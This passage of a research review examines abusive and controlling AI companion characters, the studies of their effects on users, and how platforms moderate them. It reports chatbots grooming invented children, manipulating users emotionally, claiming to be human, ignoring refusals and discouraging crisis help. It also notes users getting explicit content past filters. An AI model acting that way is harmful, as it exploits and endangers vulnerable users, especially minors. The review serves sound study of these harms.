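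In another scenario, the user was supposed to start a sexual role-play and suddenly say "stop". Only 2.1% of the replies were harmful, which seems to contradict the complaints about ignored refusals. Replika may have improved after early 2023, when the complaints in the taxonomy's data end. But the published example from this scenario reverses the roles. The simulated incel tells Replika to stop acting scared, and Replika objects. If other runs went the same way, the 2.1% partly measures whether Replika gives in to a user's aggression, and is weaker evidence of whether Replika stops its own aggression.

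Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI and collected 1,586 message pairs, in which 35.7% of the replies were harmful. They used two characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and passed over openly toxic ones such as "Toxic Girlfriend", "Handsome and Toxic Boyfriend" and "Alice the Bully".

The 35.7% is a useful comparison level for ordinary romantic characters, but it comes from only two characters. One of them, "Arranged Girlfriend", is an odd choice for a neutral character because arranged relationships are a common trope on the platform. More importantly, the test measured how a character responds to somebody else's dangerous plans or beliefs. A cruel boyfriend might score better than a kind one in some scenarios because he'd be less inclined to agree with anything. To learn what an abusive definition adds, researchers would have to test "Handsome and Toxic Boyfriend"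 with the same users and count his abusive behavior toward them as well as the harmful behavior he allows.

### Adults posing as children

ParentsTogether Action, an American advocacy group for families, tested Character.AI in 2025 with the Heat Initiative, a children's online safety campaign group. For ParentsTogether Action's report *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adult researchers opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and told each character the child's age. They talked to 50 characters for 15 minutes each, then had longer conversations with the 26 that contributed ideas of their own.

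Researchers logged 669 harmful interactions in about 50 hours, or one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence and self-harm, 58 mental-health risks and 44 hate speech. The emotional manipulation included characters claiming to be human, saying they felt abandoned or telling the child to keep secrets from parents.

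Several of these characters were not obvious villains. Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, told a 13-year-old that the only two friends who came to her birthday party had come to mock her. A version of the Doctor from *Doctor Who* told a 14-year-old that the two of them had once been in love and that he used to hit the teenager. When the teenager asked how they could know it wouldn't happen again, he promised that it wouldn't and kissed them. This sequence of violence, promise and affection is familiar from accounts of abusive relationships, but nothing in the television series suggests it.

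The model probably improvised the violent past, though a creator might have written it into the Doctor's definition. The Doctor had already said that the 14-year-old had amnesia about part of their past, and a hidden history of abuse is a dramatic way to fill the gap.

The total of 669 is harder to interpret than the individual transcripts. ParentsTogether Action counted each reply containing harmful content as one instance but didn't report the total number of replies, so there is no rate to compare with the 35.7%. The definitions were broad and included flirting, excessive praise and "mimicking human connection". The report gives no measure of how often two people would classify a reply the same way. Dropping the 24 less talkative characters also left more time for those most likely to say something striking.

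The testers raised sensitive subjects on purpose in some conversations, and in others a character raised them first. When the invented 14-year-old Amir said that he didn't need the children at school, the superhero Gwen Stacy agreed that they made an unstoppable team. When he asked for help hiding his phone in class, she suggested ways to do it. A lonely boy might well say the same things, so the test shows what such a boy could hear, but not how often real teenagers hear it. The report doesn't include a reply from Character.AI.

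### Characters that go too far and characters that don't go far enough

Some Reddit users complain that characters turn romantic or sexual without encouragement. One user, posting in a forum that Kieserman and colleagues drew on, wanted a character to fall in love slowly, but wrote, "All I did was give a single compliment and then she immediately proposed". Others reported parent characters flirting during family role-play. Another user, who found sexual assault distressing to read about, posted a character's description of coercive sex and included a warning for readers who felt the same.

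The opposite complaint was far more common. Users said that Character.AI's filters cut replies off at the climax of a scene and blocked even cuddling. Many thought the filters had also made the characters duller. One said a favourite character used to be adventurous but now "never takes any initiative". Users shared ways of getting explicit scenes past the filter and congratulated those who succeeded.

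Both complaints can be accurate. A user who wants a slow courtship and a user who wants a ruthless captor may be talking to the same model, which has to infer what each of them likes from only a few lines of text. But forum posts aren't a survey, and the researchers' set doesn't show how many people had a frightening experience, closed the app and never mentioned it.

Users also disagree about who is to blame when a scene goes wrong. Some blame inexperienced creators, and some creators accept this and withdraw a character to rewrite it. Other creators warn in the greeting that they can't control what the character will say. When one user complained of an aggressive reply, another asked what they had done to make the character act like that. That's an unkind question to ask someone who is upset, but in role-play the user's own messages sometimes do prompt the aggression.

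### Whether a violent definition gives a violent chat

The existing datasets don't directly show how persona definitions affect abusive dynamics during a conversation. Kieserman and colleagues have persona definitions but no chats, and the chats in Chu and colleagues' dataset come without the characters' definitions. Juneja and Lomidze have chats with known characters but left out the violent ones.

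Indirect evidence suggests that a character's description is only fairly loosely connected to how abusive a chat becomes. The Doctor and Replika show that a chat can turn violent or coercive without an abusive character description. Complaints about tame characters suggest that many characters written as villains are milder than users want. The filter removes some of their lines, and the model's tendency to write cheerful replies probably softens others, since chatbots in the Reddit screenshots were less angry than the people talking to them. Users can also steer a chat with a character like "Cold Mafia Husband" toward a harmless activity such as baking.

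Still, the definition very likely affects the odds of a chat becoming abusive, as short personality descriptions did in the laboratory experiments, and it is present from the first reply. It should matter most when the user plays along and least when the user pushes back early or introduces a different story. A mild definition does not reliably prevent abuse, particularly in a long chat.

The share of conversations that are violent therefore can't be inferred from the 22% of popular characters labeled violent. Some of those characters aren't violent in most of their chats, and some violent chats involve characters outside the 22%. Estimating the share would require a sample of complete conversations, with the character definitions and the users' consent. Character.AI has the conversations and definitions, but outside researchers have had to rely on what users chose to post.

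## What is known about effects on users

The evidence on how AI characters affect users is mostly self-reported, and little of it concerns abusive characters in particular. If an AI boyfriend questions a user about someone she knows every evening for three months, she may start to see such questioning as normal, or she may enjoy the drama and think no differently about real boyfriends. There are arguments for both outcomes, and both may well occur in different people.

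### What the competing accounts predict

Bhat (2025) argues in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* that long exposure to characters who disregard refusal can make blurred boundaries seem normal, especially to adolescents who are still learning what a relationship is. In role-play, users also practise their responses to these characters. When Jess writes that Sam is only a friend and Rob calms down, she has practised appeasement and seen it work. If exposure and practice normalise control in this way, heavy users of jealous characters should become more tolerant of jealousy in real partners than equally heavy users of easy-going characters. The change should be largest in people who have few real relationships to compare with the fictional one.

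The opposing argument is that fiction gives users a safe distance. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that some people use Character.AI to explore stigmatised interests in private, including relationships with unequal power. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees compared herself to "the director on set". According to *My Dataset of Love* (2025), an AI partner that seems dominant often reflects the user's preferences. A user who asked for the dominance and can stop it has not suffered the loss of freedom that is the core of coercive control. On this account, her views of real partners should stay the same, or she might get better at spotting control.

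The protection depends on her continuing to direct the interaction. Another of Pang and colleagues' interviewees felt that abandoning an AI partner would be irresponsible, so a person with complete technical control can still feel unable to leave.

Interactivity supports both arguments, which makes the comparison with romance novels less useful. Jess can make the heroine walk out, which a novel's reader can't do, but may also have to write the heroine's apology. Bhat draws a related contrast with role-playing games among people, where the other players and their shared norms offer some protection that a model doesn't.

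Role-playing past abuse might help a survivor gain mastery over the experience, or it might retraumatise them. A single session would look much the same in both cases. Over time, a survivor who is gaining mastery should find the scenes less distressing and need them less, while one who is being retraumatised should stay as distressed or become more so, and may need more extreme scenes.

Creators usually cast the user as the target of abuse, but a user can also play the abuser, for example by bullying a mild character. Bhat notes that characters may respond with affection or compliance even when the user's messages simulate manipulation or emotional harm. The user would then be practicing controlling someone without facing the consequences that might discourage it.

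### What young adults say they learned

The best evidence on attitudes comes from Chen and Hiniker's interviews with sixteen young adults about their AI relationships. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) is evidently about the same sixteen people, so the two papers count as one sample.

One participant, a 21-year-old woman, spent several months with a Character.AI boyfriend whom another user had taken from a book she didn't know. At first he seemed a gentleman, but later he called her an idiot and told her to change out of a dress before a party because it would attract looks. When she tried to end the relationship, he threatened suicide. The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

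She also said that the character had taught her what to look for in a partner, and that she would now watch for possessiveness. This is the opposite of what the normalisation account predicts. But she blamed him for distorting her expectations in another way. He was a multimillionaire with a mansion and a sports car, and for a while she thought such men might be easy to find.

Her case fits the safe-distance account poorly too, because she hadn't chosen a possessive man and didn't know she was getting one. She wanted platforms to filter what such characters say. Her case is also weak evidence against normalisation in general, because someone who had come to regard the remark about the dress as reasonable might never have mentioned it to an interviewer.

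Another woman's Character.AI companion acted jealous when she said she had a boyfriend. She started calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend", and the companion responded a little better. This is the kind of appeasement the normalisation account describes, although she disliked the companion's jealousy, and nobody knows whether she would appease a real man in the same way. She also said the companion had made her calmer when other people lash out at her. That may be a useful skill, but it could also help her put up with an abusive partner.

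A third woman, aged 20, had never had a relationship before her AI one, and said her companion had taught her what it means to love someone. In their role-play he was a professor and she was his student, and he became obsessed with a male student sitting next to her. He accused her of being unfaithful and made her explain herself again and again. She thought he was being "completely unreasonable", but also described him as pretty much her ideal type. Someone can recognise jealousy as unreasonable without deciding that it rules a man out, and a questionnaire about attitudes might measure only one of these judgements.

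Two of the men learned very different things from companions with no abusive script. One had dated a woman who disliked him talking to anyone else. His ChatGPT companion encouraged him to live his own life, which confused him at first but later seemed healthier to him. The other said he now wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient", because he had created his companion and she accepted him unconditionally. He knew this wasn't realistic. His wish is the closest example in these interviews to practising control, and it came from his companion's compliance, not from scenes in which he hurt her.

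Chen and Hiniker argue that manipulative companions may teach young adults "distorted scripts" for a healthy relationship, but they didn't measure this. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* warns that its findings are participants' own perceptions and shouldn't be read as causal effects.

### Consent and replayed trauma

Bhat surveyed many more people, in less detail. In January 2025, 344 Character.AI users answered an anonymous survey that Bhat had posted in two Reddit forums, one for users in general and one for people recovering from heavy use. Bhat grouped the open-ended answers into seven themes, and one person could appear under several.

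| Theme | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Characters as mirrors of the user's own feelings and needs | 308 | 89.5% |
| A sense of growing together with the character | 291 | 84.5% |
| Loss of control over use | 265 | 77.0% |
| Boundary erosion and consent confusion | 256 | 74.4% |
| Practising emotional skills, or replacing people | 219 | 63.7% |
| Unease about the attachment | 196 | 56.9% |
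| Hypersexualisation and trauma re-enactment | 104 | 30.2% |

The 74.4% for boundaries and consent is startling and seems at odds with the paper's text, which attributes such experiences to "a subset of participants". The survey asked people directly whether a conversation had ever felt uncomfortable, unsafe, too realistic or emotionally confusing, so many of the 256 may have been describing a single bad experience. Recruiting in a recovery forum would also raise the figure. One person coded all the answers, so there is no check on whether another reader would have sorted them the same way.

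The answers Bhat quotes are still troubling. One respondent tried to set a boundary and the character "kept pushing". Another felt trapped by a character's cruel remarks about their body, as though they had to keep responding. These quotations support the claim that the chats felt coercive at the time, but not Bhat's broader conclusion that such chats can undermine users' understanding of consent, because a person who can say that a character ignored a boundary still has a working idea of what a boundary is.

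The trauma theme covers both extreme or compulsive sexual role-play and the replaying of past trauma, so fewer than 104 people may have replayed trauma. One of them wrote that having complete control over scenes that recreated the feelings of their trauma "made me addicted to it". They called it a desperate attempt to cope with something they had been unable to control.

A Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' data reported success with nearly the same practice, role-playing situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes. The user valued the chats as a controlled setting in which nobody could get hurt, and said the practice had helped them find better strategies and had become an important part of their recovery. They didn't say whether the situations involved abuse.

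Both people singled out control, but one said it helped them and the other said it kept them coming back. Each account fits one of the two predictions about re-enactment, and the two accounts can't show which outcome is more common. The forums also attract different people. People helped by role-play would have little reason to join a recovery forum, and people badly hurt by it might avoid every forum on the subject. A better study would track the same people's distress over several months of replaying such scenes.

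Unexpected scenes are a different case. The user who was upset by a character's account of coercive sex, and who posted it with a warning, hadn't set out to replay anything. A survivor who benefits from a scene she planned could still be hurt by a similar one she didn't expect.

Survivors don't necessarily look for abusive characters. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, describes 200 affectionate posts in which users mostly praised their partners as supportive and non-judgmental. Several users said the relationship helped them cope with past relational trauma. A teenager with a poor relationship at home might likewise create a kind father instead of a cruel one. Users with possessive characters aren't necessarily survivors, either.

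### Compulsive use, especially among teenagers

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 posts from Character.AI's main Reddit forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. It compared the posts with six signs psychologists use to identify behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of one's life.

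In 60 of the posts, teenagers were frustrated that they couldn't cut down. In 43 they described a strong attachment to a character, and in 24 they had lost or neglected relationships with people. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others had lost sleep or neglected their schoolwork. Those who explained why they had started mentioned coping with distress or loneliness more often than creativity or boredom. Some stopped after making friends or finding a boyfriend, and others because the filters had made the chats dull.

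These numbers don't measure how common overreliance is, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". Nearly every post was therefore bound to describe a problem. A language model judged from the text whether a teenager had written each post, and the researchers then removed irrelevant posts by hand. The model agreed fairly well with a human reader on a test set of 100 posts (a kappa of 0.74), but an adult could have pretended to be a teenager.

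The posts contain little about abusive scripts. The characters teenagers mentioned were often substitutes for someone missing from their lives, such as a parent, a best friend or a girlfriend. One teenager took comfort in a character they called a "green flag father", meaning one who showed the signs of a good parent. Another lost interest after Character.AI restricted violent content, so violence was evidently part of the appeal. Namvarpour and colleagues think teenagers may have been looking for intense experiences that are hard to find safely elsewhere.

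Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 posts about "addiction" from several forums. Some users shared screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. One user averaged almost seven hours a day, hoping to cure their loneliness, but found that this made it worse. Another was grateful that Character.AI had drawn them away from addictions they considered more harmful. Hours of use alone can't establish whether use is harmful, because they don't show what the person would otherwise be doing.

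These two studies and Bhat's survey overlap, so they are not three independent confirmations. Namvarpour and colleagues and Kieserman and colleagues both quote a user who spent breaks, lunch and all their time at home on the site and skipped classes for it. The wording is so close that both quotations probably come from the same post. Bhat recruited in the forum that Namvarpour and colleagues searched. All three studies draw on people who discuss Character.AI on Reddit, particularly those who worry about their use.

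Compulsive use is relevant to whether abusive characters make abuse seem normal, because it increases users' exposure to them. A teenager who spends most of the day with one character and stops seeing friends also loses the ordinary relationships that might make the character's behaviour look strange.

Conflict may keep people chatting. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed had an AI boyfriend on the service BIMOBIMO. He would angrily block her during arguments, and she then had to win him back. Making up used her free messages so quickly that she often had to pay for more. In a case like hers, a quarrelsome script could increase use and the company's revenue even if the user never came to think such quarrels were normal.

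### Well-being among adult users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, avoided some of the problems with Reddit by surveying 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. (This is a different team from the one that classified Replika's harmful behaviours.) They measured well-being with six questions about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. Of the participants, 237 also donated 4,664 chat sessions, so the researchers could compare what people said about their use with what they did.

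In the study, only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". People who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users who chatted as intensively. The difference was 0.48 on the study's scale, about the same as that between single people and those with a partner (0.47). The gap was smaller but still present when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions or from their chats.

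More intensive use went with higher well-being overall, except in the analysis based on chat histories. The pattern changes when the two groups are separated. In the model for people's stated main purpose, the part of well-being that depends on intensity and companionship is

0.30 × intensity − 0.40 × companionship − 0.31 × intensity × companionship

where companionship is 1 for people who came mainly for it and 0 for everyone else. For everyone else, each extra unit of intensity goes with a rise of 0.30. For people who came for companionship, the change is 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, or practically nothing. Heavier use therefore went with greater well-being in one group and made no visible difference in the other, so the gap between them widened.

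The downside was clearer for self-disclosure, meaning telling a chatbot personal things. Among people who came for companionship, each extra unit of self-disclosure was associated with a 0.30 drop in well-being, while among other users it was associated with a slight rise. But neither this result nor the one for intensity held when the researchers instead used people's descriptions to identify who came for companionship.

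These findings don't establish that companionship with a character makes people unhappy. Zhang and colleagues point out that unhappy people may be more likely to seek it and to use it heavily. People with fewer close friends and relatives were indeed more likely to come for companionship. Companionship with a character didn't seem to make up for the lower well-being associated with a small social circle, but a single survey can't show how those people would have felt without it.

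The study is only indirectly relevant to abusive scripts. The researchers found "risky and dark roleplay", meaning illicit or taboo scenes, in 30.7% of the donated sessions. This category covers more than abuse between partners, and the main analyses of well-being don't compare people who did and didn't have such sessions. A woman who plays a mafia boss's captive for fun might well give entertainment as her main purpose, which would put her in the group whose heavier use went with higher well-being. Someone who relies on a gentle character for company would be in the other group. A person's reason for chatting may matter more than how cruel the character is, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

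Research on couples also leaves cause and effect unclear. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* links such use to less stable relationships and poorer communication. Chatbot use could harm a relationship, but a bad relationship could also easily lead someone to a chatbot.

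One researcher has looked at attitudes more directly. In Syracuse University's *Communications, Law & Policy Researcher Examines Use of AI* (2026), she says that for some users, companion use was related to "less healthy romantic beliefs and behaviors", though it didn't necessarily cause them. The normalisation account predicts this kind of result, but the finding concerns AI companions in general. If the link also appears with kind companions, abusive scripts can't be the whole explanation.

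### Experiments so far

No experiment or long-term study appears to have measured people's attitudes to jealousy, control or consent before and after role-play with an abusive character. The closest is an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), in which 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for about 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In the most coercive reply, the companion grabbed the user by the arm and said, "No, you're not going." Participants then rated how the reply had made them feel. These ratings capture immediate reactions to a single reply, in a group with an average age of 42. They can't show whether months of such replies would change what people accept from a partner.

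Other trials last long enough but address companionship in general. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers assigned people to chat with Replika or play games for three weeks, to see how this affected their social lives. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week trial with 2,028 people that varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user.

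The same design would work for jealousy. Researchers could assign adults at random to a jealous Rob or an easy-going one for four weeks, and ask them before, afterwards and some months later how acceptable it is for a partner to check someone's phone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between the groups, a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

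people in each group, or about 880 in total if 11% dropped out, as they did in the four-week trial. That is less than half the size of that trial. Letting some participants choose their Rob would also test the safe-distance account, which predicts that a jealous character does less harm to people who wanted one.

Assigning an abusive character to a 14-year-old or to someone who had recently left a violent partner would be much harder to justify, and results from other adults wouldn't establish how these characters affect either group. Teenagers have less experience to compare with a script, but they are also used to pretend play, and Namvarpour and colleagues don't regard a bond with a chatbot as harmful in itself. Some survivors may be unusually vulnerable to these scenes, while others may know exactly what they want from them.

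For both groups, researchers could instead follow people who already use such characters and compare them with similar people who use gentler ones. This would be weaker evidence, because people who choose a jealous boyfriend character may already have had different views of jealousy. Under-18s can no longer chat freely on Character.AI, so researchers studying teenagers would have to rely on its former users or on other platforms.

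## How platforms moderate characters and chats

A platform can set rules for creators, check the text on the creation form, take down published characters and filter replies during a chat. It can also label characters, rank them lower in search results or keep minors out. Most of these checks work best on things that are easy to name, such as slurs and explicit sex, so Rob, who only asks who drove Jess home, would probably pass nearly all of them.

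### What the written rules allow

JanitorAI's *Violence*, a policy page last updated in June 2026, lets creators write about domestic abuse, coercive control, manipulation and financial abuse if they label the character, don't glorify the abuse and don't target real people. Creators may also write about rape and dubious consent in strictly fictional stories that don't endorse them in real life. They may not show physical abuse in pictures or copy a real case. The site is for adults and, under its *Characters & Personas* policy, permanently bans users it reasonably suspects are under 18.

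The condition against glorifying coercive control seems to be recent. In October 2025, JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines* prohibited glorifying domestic abuse, but for coercive control they required only warnings and a ban on real people and events. The newer condition is hard to apply to the possessive partner, because much of his appeal is that his jealousy proves his love. Depending on how strict they are, moderators could judge almost every popular version of him to be glorification, or none.

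Character.AI's rules are vaguer on this point. Its community guidelines, as captured in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, prohibit users from posting real-world violence, harassment, extremist ideologies and child sexual abuse material, among other things. The harassment ban clearly covers one user tormenting another, but it's less certain whether it covers a fictional husband tormenting the person who chose to chat with him. McGlynn and colleagues found no public document that governs the model's part in abusive role-play.

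Chub AI makes such characters easy to find. McGlynn and colleagues report that it suggests "domestic abuse" and "violent rape" as standard categories.

Platforms with strict rules also may not enforce them. McGlynn and colleagues say that platforms often prohibit harassment, grooming and sexual abuse, but their chatbots still produce such scenes, and that some companies don't actively look for violations. They call the terms of service "works of fiction" when it comes to violence against women and girls.

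### Keyword checks on the creation form

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to compare the creator's text with a list of forbidden words. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI's form has a basic check of this kind, which blocks some slurs and profanity. They also found a published character described as a "pedophile", which was still online several months after they reported it to the company.

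One character among millions doesn't show how often the check fails. But the word involved is one of the easiest to put on a list, and in this case a direct report from researchers didn't work either.

A longer list of blocked words, with terms like "jealous" and "obsessive", would catch some abusive scripts. It would also flag a detective obsessed with an old case and a woman hiding from a jealous ex-husband. If the form rejected their text, creators could soon learn to write "devoted" instead.

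### Why control is harder to catch than a slur

Controlling language often sounds affectionate. Rob's description contains the sentence "I just like to know where she is", which has no suspicious words and could come from a kind man. A program that judges meaning would do better than a word list, but even careful human readers might disagree about that sentence.

A series of messages may also be harmful even if each one is harmless by itself. Suppose that on Monday Rob asks Jess to text him when she arrives. On Wednesday he remarks that she was vague about who was there. On Friday he is hurt that she's seeing Sam, and on Sunday he offers to cook if she stays in. If a filter checks one reply at a time, there is no good reason for it to block any of these. To find the pattern, the software would have to track which behaviours are repeated, whether Jess objected and what Rob did afterwards.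 That means processing long stretches of chat repeatedly, and somebody would have to decide how much repetition counts as a pattern.

Moderation is also difficult because platforms allow fiction. Even software that detected coercive control perfectly couldn't determine from the script alone whether the user wanted it. A woman who enjoys being interrogated by "Cold Mafia Husband" and one who finds the same scene frightening could have identical chats until one of them objects, and even an objection may be part of the story. A platform therefore needs information from outside the text to protect the second woman without disrupting the first one's chat.

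### Predicting risk from a character's traits

Wei and colleagues tried to identify risky characters without searching for particular words. They trained several kinds of classifier on features such as personality, occupation and popularity to predict which characters had given an unusually high share of unsafe answers in their benchmark. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.81.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged characters that really are riskier, and recall is the share of riskier characters that the classifier flags. The formula is

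F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that flagged only the single most obvious villain would have perfect precision but almost no recall, so its F1 would be close to 0. One that flagged everybody would have perfect recall. If half the characters in the test were riskier, its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 would be 0.67. Against that comparison, 0.81 is useful but far from decisive.

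The test was also easier than screening a whole catalogue because it left out characters with middling scores. Wei and colleagues counted a character as riskier if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average, and as safer if its score was below the average. They excluded those in between, reasoning that either label would be acceptable. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of characters would be riskier, 50% safer and 34% excluded.

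The following example shows how much the middle could matter. Suppose that the classifier flags 81% of riskier characters and wrongly flags 19% of safer ones, which would give an F1 of 0.81 on a test with equal numbers of each. In a catalogue of 10,000, it would correctly flag 1,296 of the 1,600 riskier characters and wrongly flag 950 of the 5,000 safer ones. If it also flagged half of the 3,400 middling ones, that would add 1,700. The share of flags on characters in the riskier group would be

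1,296 ÷ (1,296 + 950 + 1,700) ≈ 0.33

or one in three. The real proportion could be better or worse, because nobody has published how the classifier treats the middle group.

Predictions for single categories of harm were weaker. The best F1 was 0.75 for security threats, 0.71 for persuasion and manipulation, 0.70 for toxic content, 0.59 for adult content and 0.56 for defamation. None of these categories specifically covers controlling behavior by a character toward the user. A classifier for abusive scripts would need chats that people had judged to be controlling, and no public collection of these seems to exist.

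Wei and colleagues suggest showing predictions to creators while they write, since some may not realise that a description will lead to unsafe replies. This is probably the best use of such an uncertain tool, because a mistaken warning that men like Rob tend to turn nasty would waste only a few seconds of his creator's time. If the platform mistakenly deleted Rob, his creator would lose the character and users could no longer continue their stories with him.

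### Review and removal after publication

Once a character is public, a platform can wait for complaints or look for problems itself. Human review of all 18 million characters on Character.AI would be nearly impossible. At one minute per character, a reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to read them all.

But most characters get very few interactions. The 1.6% that attracted most of the interactions in Lee and Joseph's sample would come to 288,000 characters, which a team of thirty could read in about a month at a minute each. A minute is enough for a greeting and a tagline but not a long definition, and new characters would keep arriving. Still, a company could have a person read every character that becomes popular.

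Character.AI has removed characters in bulk. Futurism reported that its Harry Potter characters had disappeared, along with others from *Game of Thrones*, the DC comics universe and *Looney Tunes*. Some had received millions of chats. The company said that it had removed a group of characters for violating copyright law or its policies, and that it moderates user-created characters proactively. When asked, it didn't directly say whether Warner Bros. Discovery, which holds the film rights, had requested the removals.

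Some characters are harder to find than Bugs Bunny, whose name is in the text, because their text suggests the opposite of what they do. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, describes a large number of suicide-themed characters that Futurism found on Character.AI in late 2024. Their profiles often claimed expertise in "suicide prevention" or "mental health support", but in chats they drew users into scenes that romanticised suicide. One, "Angel to Dead", took offence when the tester wanted to seek help from people, and it discouraged contacting a crisis line.

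A reviewer who read only those profiles might have approved them, or even recommended them to a user in distress. Somebody has to talk to such a character to catch it. Dupré calls Character.AI's moderation deeply reactive. The investigation gives good reason to believe that, but because it was a search for bad characters, it can't show what share of the catalogue they made up.

JanitorAI scans character images with automated moderation and asks users to report harmless images that the scan flagged and forbidden ones that it missed.

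### Filters on replies

During the chat, an output filter checks each reply the model writes. A separate classifier scores the reply for something like sexual content or violence, and the software blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A company can also put an instruction in the prompt, such as telling the character never to describe sex, with the filter as a backup for when the model doesn't follow it. Kaushik Roy, a chatbot researcher quoted by Carolina News & Reporter, a student newsroom in South Carolina, explained that a model follows an instruction with high probability, so it will occasionally fail to do so.

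Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful replies but also more innocent ones. Character.AI users report that the filter has blocked cuddling scenes and let explicit ones through. One user in Kieserman and colleagues' data also complained that characters could still say degrading things about people's gender or ability.

That complaint suggests the filter was built mainly to block sexual content. If so, it might block a message in which Rob kisses Jess to apologise but allow one in which he asks her for the fourth time who was at the party.

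Even sexual content gets through fairly often. Wei and colleagues found that characters and platforms that weren't supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions in that category. The benchmark uses deliberately hard questions, so a user who never raises the subject would presumably see such replies much less often. Adult content also had the lowest rate of the sixteen categories, so platforms seem to handle it better than the others.

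The same study measured the share of safe answers that were refusals. It was 28% on JanitorAI and below 10% on Character.AI, Chub AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie. Wei and colleagues take the generally low rates as a sign that these platforms lack ways to reject harmful requests. This is plausible, but refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety. LoveScape had one of the lowest refusal rates and the lowest share of unsafe answers, while JanitorAI had the highest refusal rate of the sixteen platforms and still did worse overall than Character.AI. A character can also avoid a harmful answer by changing the subject or misunderstanding the question, which may work better than a refusal in a story.

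Carolina News & Reporter also collected users' experiences with Character.AI's filter in the winter of 2024–25. One woman had spent a lot of time trying to get sexual replies past it and found this "surprisingly easy". Another said that a character had suddenly acted out a rape during a role-play she hadn't meant to be sexual. The reporters also found screenshots of sexual content about children in a forum for people who dislike the filter. The newsroom didn't run a controlled test, and its evidence comes from users' accounts and a forum where people post their successes.

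Failed attempts to provoke harmful replies are much less likely to be published than successful ones. A journalist who tries ten characters and gets only harmless replies has no story, and users rarely post screenshots of harmless replies. The other 54% of the adult-content questions provide one of the few published counts of failed attempts.

Wei and colleagues' measurements are also getting old, since they predate Character.AI's current models and its closure of open-ended chat to minors. The complaints about blocked cuddles suggest that its filter had already become stricter by 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the benchmark since, so it is unknown whether the newer models do better.

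### Warnings and tags

JanitorAI relies heavily on labels, and it borrowed its main one from fan fiction. On Archive of Our Own, writers use the tag "Dead Dove: Do Not Eat" to tell readers to take the other tags literally. A student quoted in USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Dead Dove* explains that readers should expect the story to contain whatever the tags mention.

JanitorAI's *Dead Dove and Content Warnings*, updated in June 2026, requires the Dead Dove tag for many themes, including domestic violence, psychological abuse, doubtful consent, forced servitude and organised crime. Creators must also add specific warnings that users can see before they start a chat. Infidelity needs a warning but not the tag. Moderators add any labels a creator leaves out, and remove the character only if the misuse is repeated or malicious.

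On JanitorAI, "Cold Mafia Husband" would need the tag because of his job, even if he were gentle at home. Rob would need it only if his creator or a moderator decided that his questions amounted to psychological abuse. The rule is much harder to apply to a habit like Rob's questioning than to a named theme like the mafia.

The labels also cover only what the creator has written. JanitorAI doesn't require warnings for themes that aren't in the character's text. This is fair to creators, who can't foresee everything a model will write, but it means that a chat can include themes that aren't tagged. Kieserman and colleagues conclude that platforms will probably need to audit what characters say as well.

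Wei and colleagues argue for specific warnings in place of the usual notice that everything a character says is fiction. They cite a 2024 review of research on trigger warnings, which found that warnings didn't reduce distress and could make people more anxious beforehand. This is a good reason not to expect a label to make a scene less distressing, but it's weaker support for specific labels. Those would help mainly if people used them to avoid content, and the review's findings on avoidance were mixed. In some circumstances, a warning seemed to make people more interested.

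JanitorAI says on its page that tags help users avoid themes they dislike and help users who want those themes find them.

### Search and ranking

A platform can make a character harder to find without removing it. JanitorAI lets users block keywords, so someone who doesn't want to see kidnapping plots can hide every character that mentions one. Wei and colleagues propose letting users opt out of particular kinds of risk, for example by hiding characters likely to be toxic while keeping those with adult content. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI let users hide characters clearly intended for intimacy.

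Opt-outs depend on good labels and on users who know what they want to avoid. They do little for a 16-year-old who opens the front page and taps the first picture, so what the platform puts there by default matters more for her. If the ranking favours characters with many chats, it will also tend to favour riskier ones, since popular characters gave more unsafe answers on most of the platforms tested.

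A ranking that learns from users' behaviour could strengthen this tendency. Wei and colleagues warn that a system that infers tastes from past chats might amplify harmful content. The number of messages would not show whether a user who spent three hours arguing with a jealous character loved the experience or was trying to win the argument. No published experiment seems to have measured what happens when a platform stops recommending controlling characters but leaves them available.

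### Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers

Character.AI used to be open to anyone aged 13 or over in the United States. It restricted teenagers gradually, starting around the time of the first lawsuit over a user's death.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stricter limits on sensitive content for minors, a reminder after an hour of chatting, and clearer notices that characters aren't real people |
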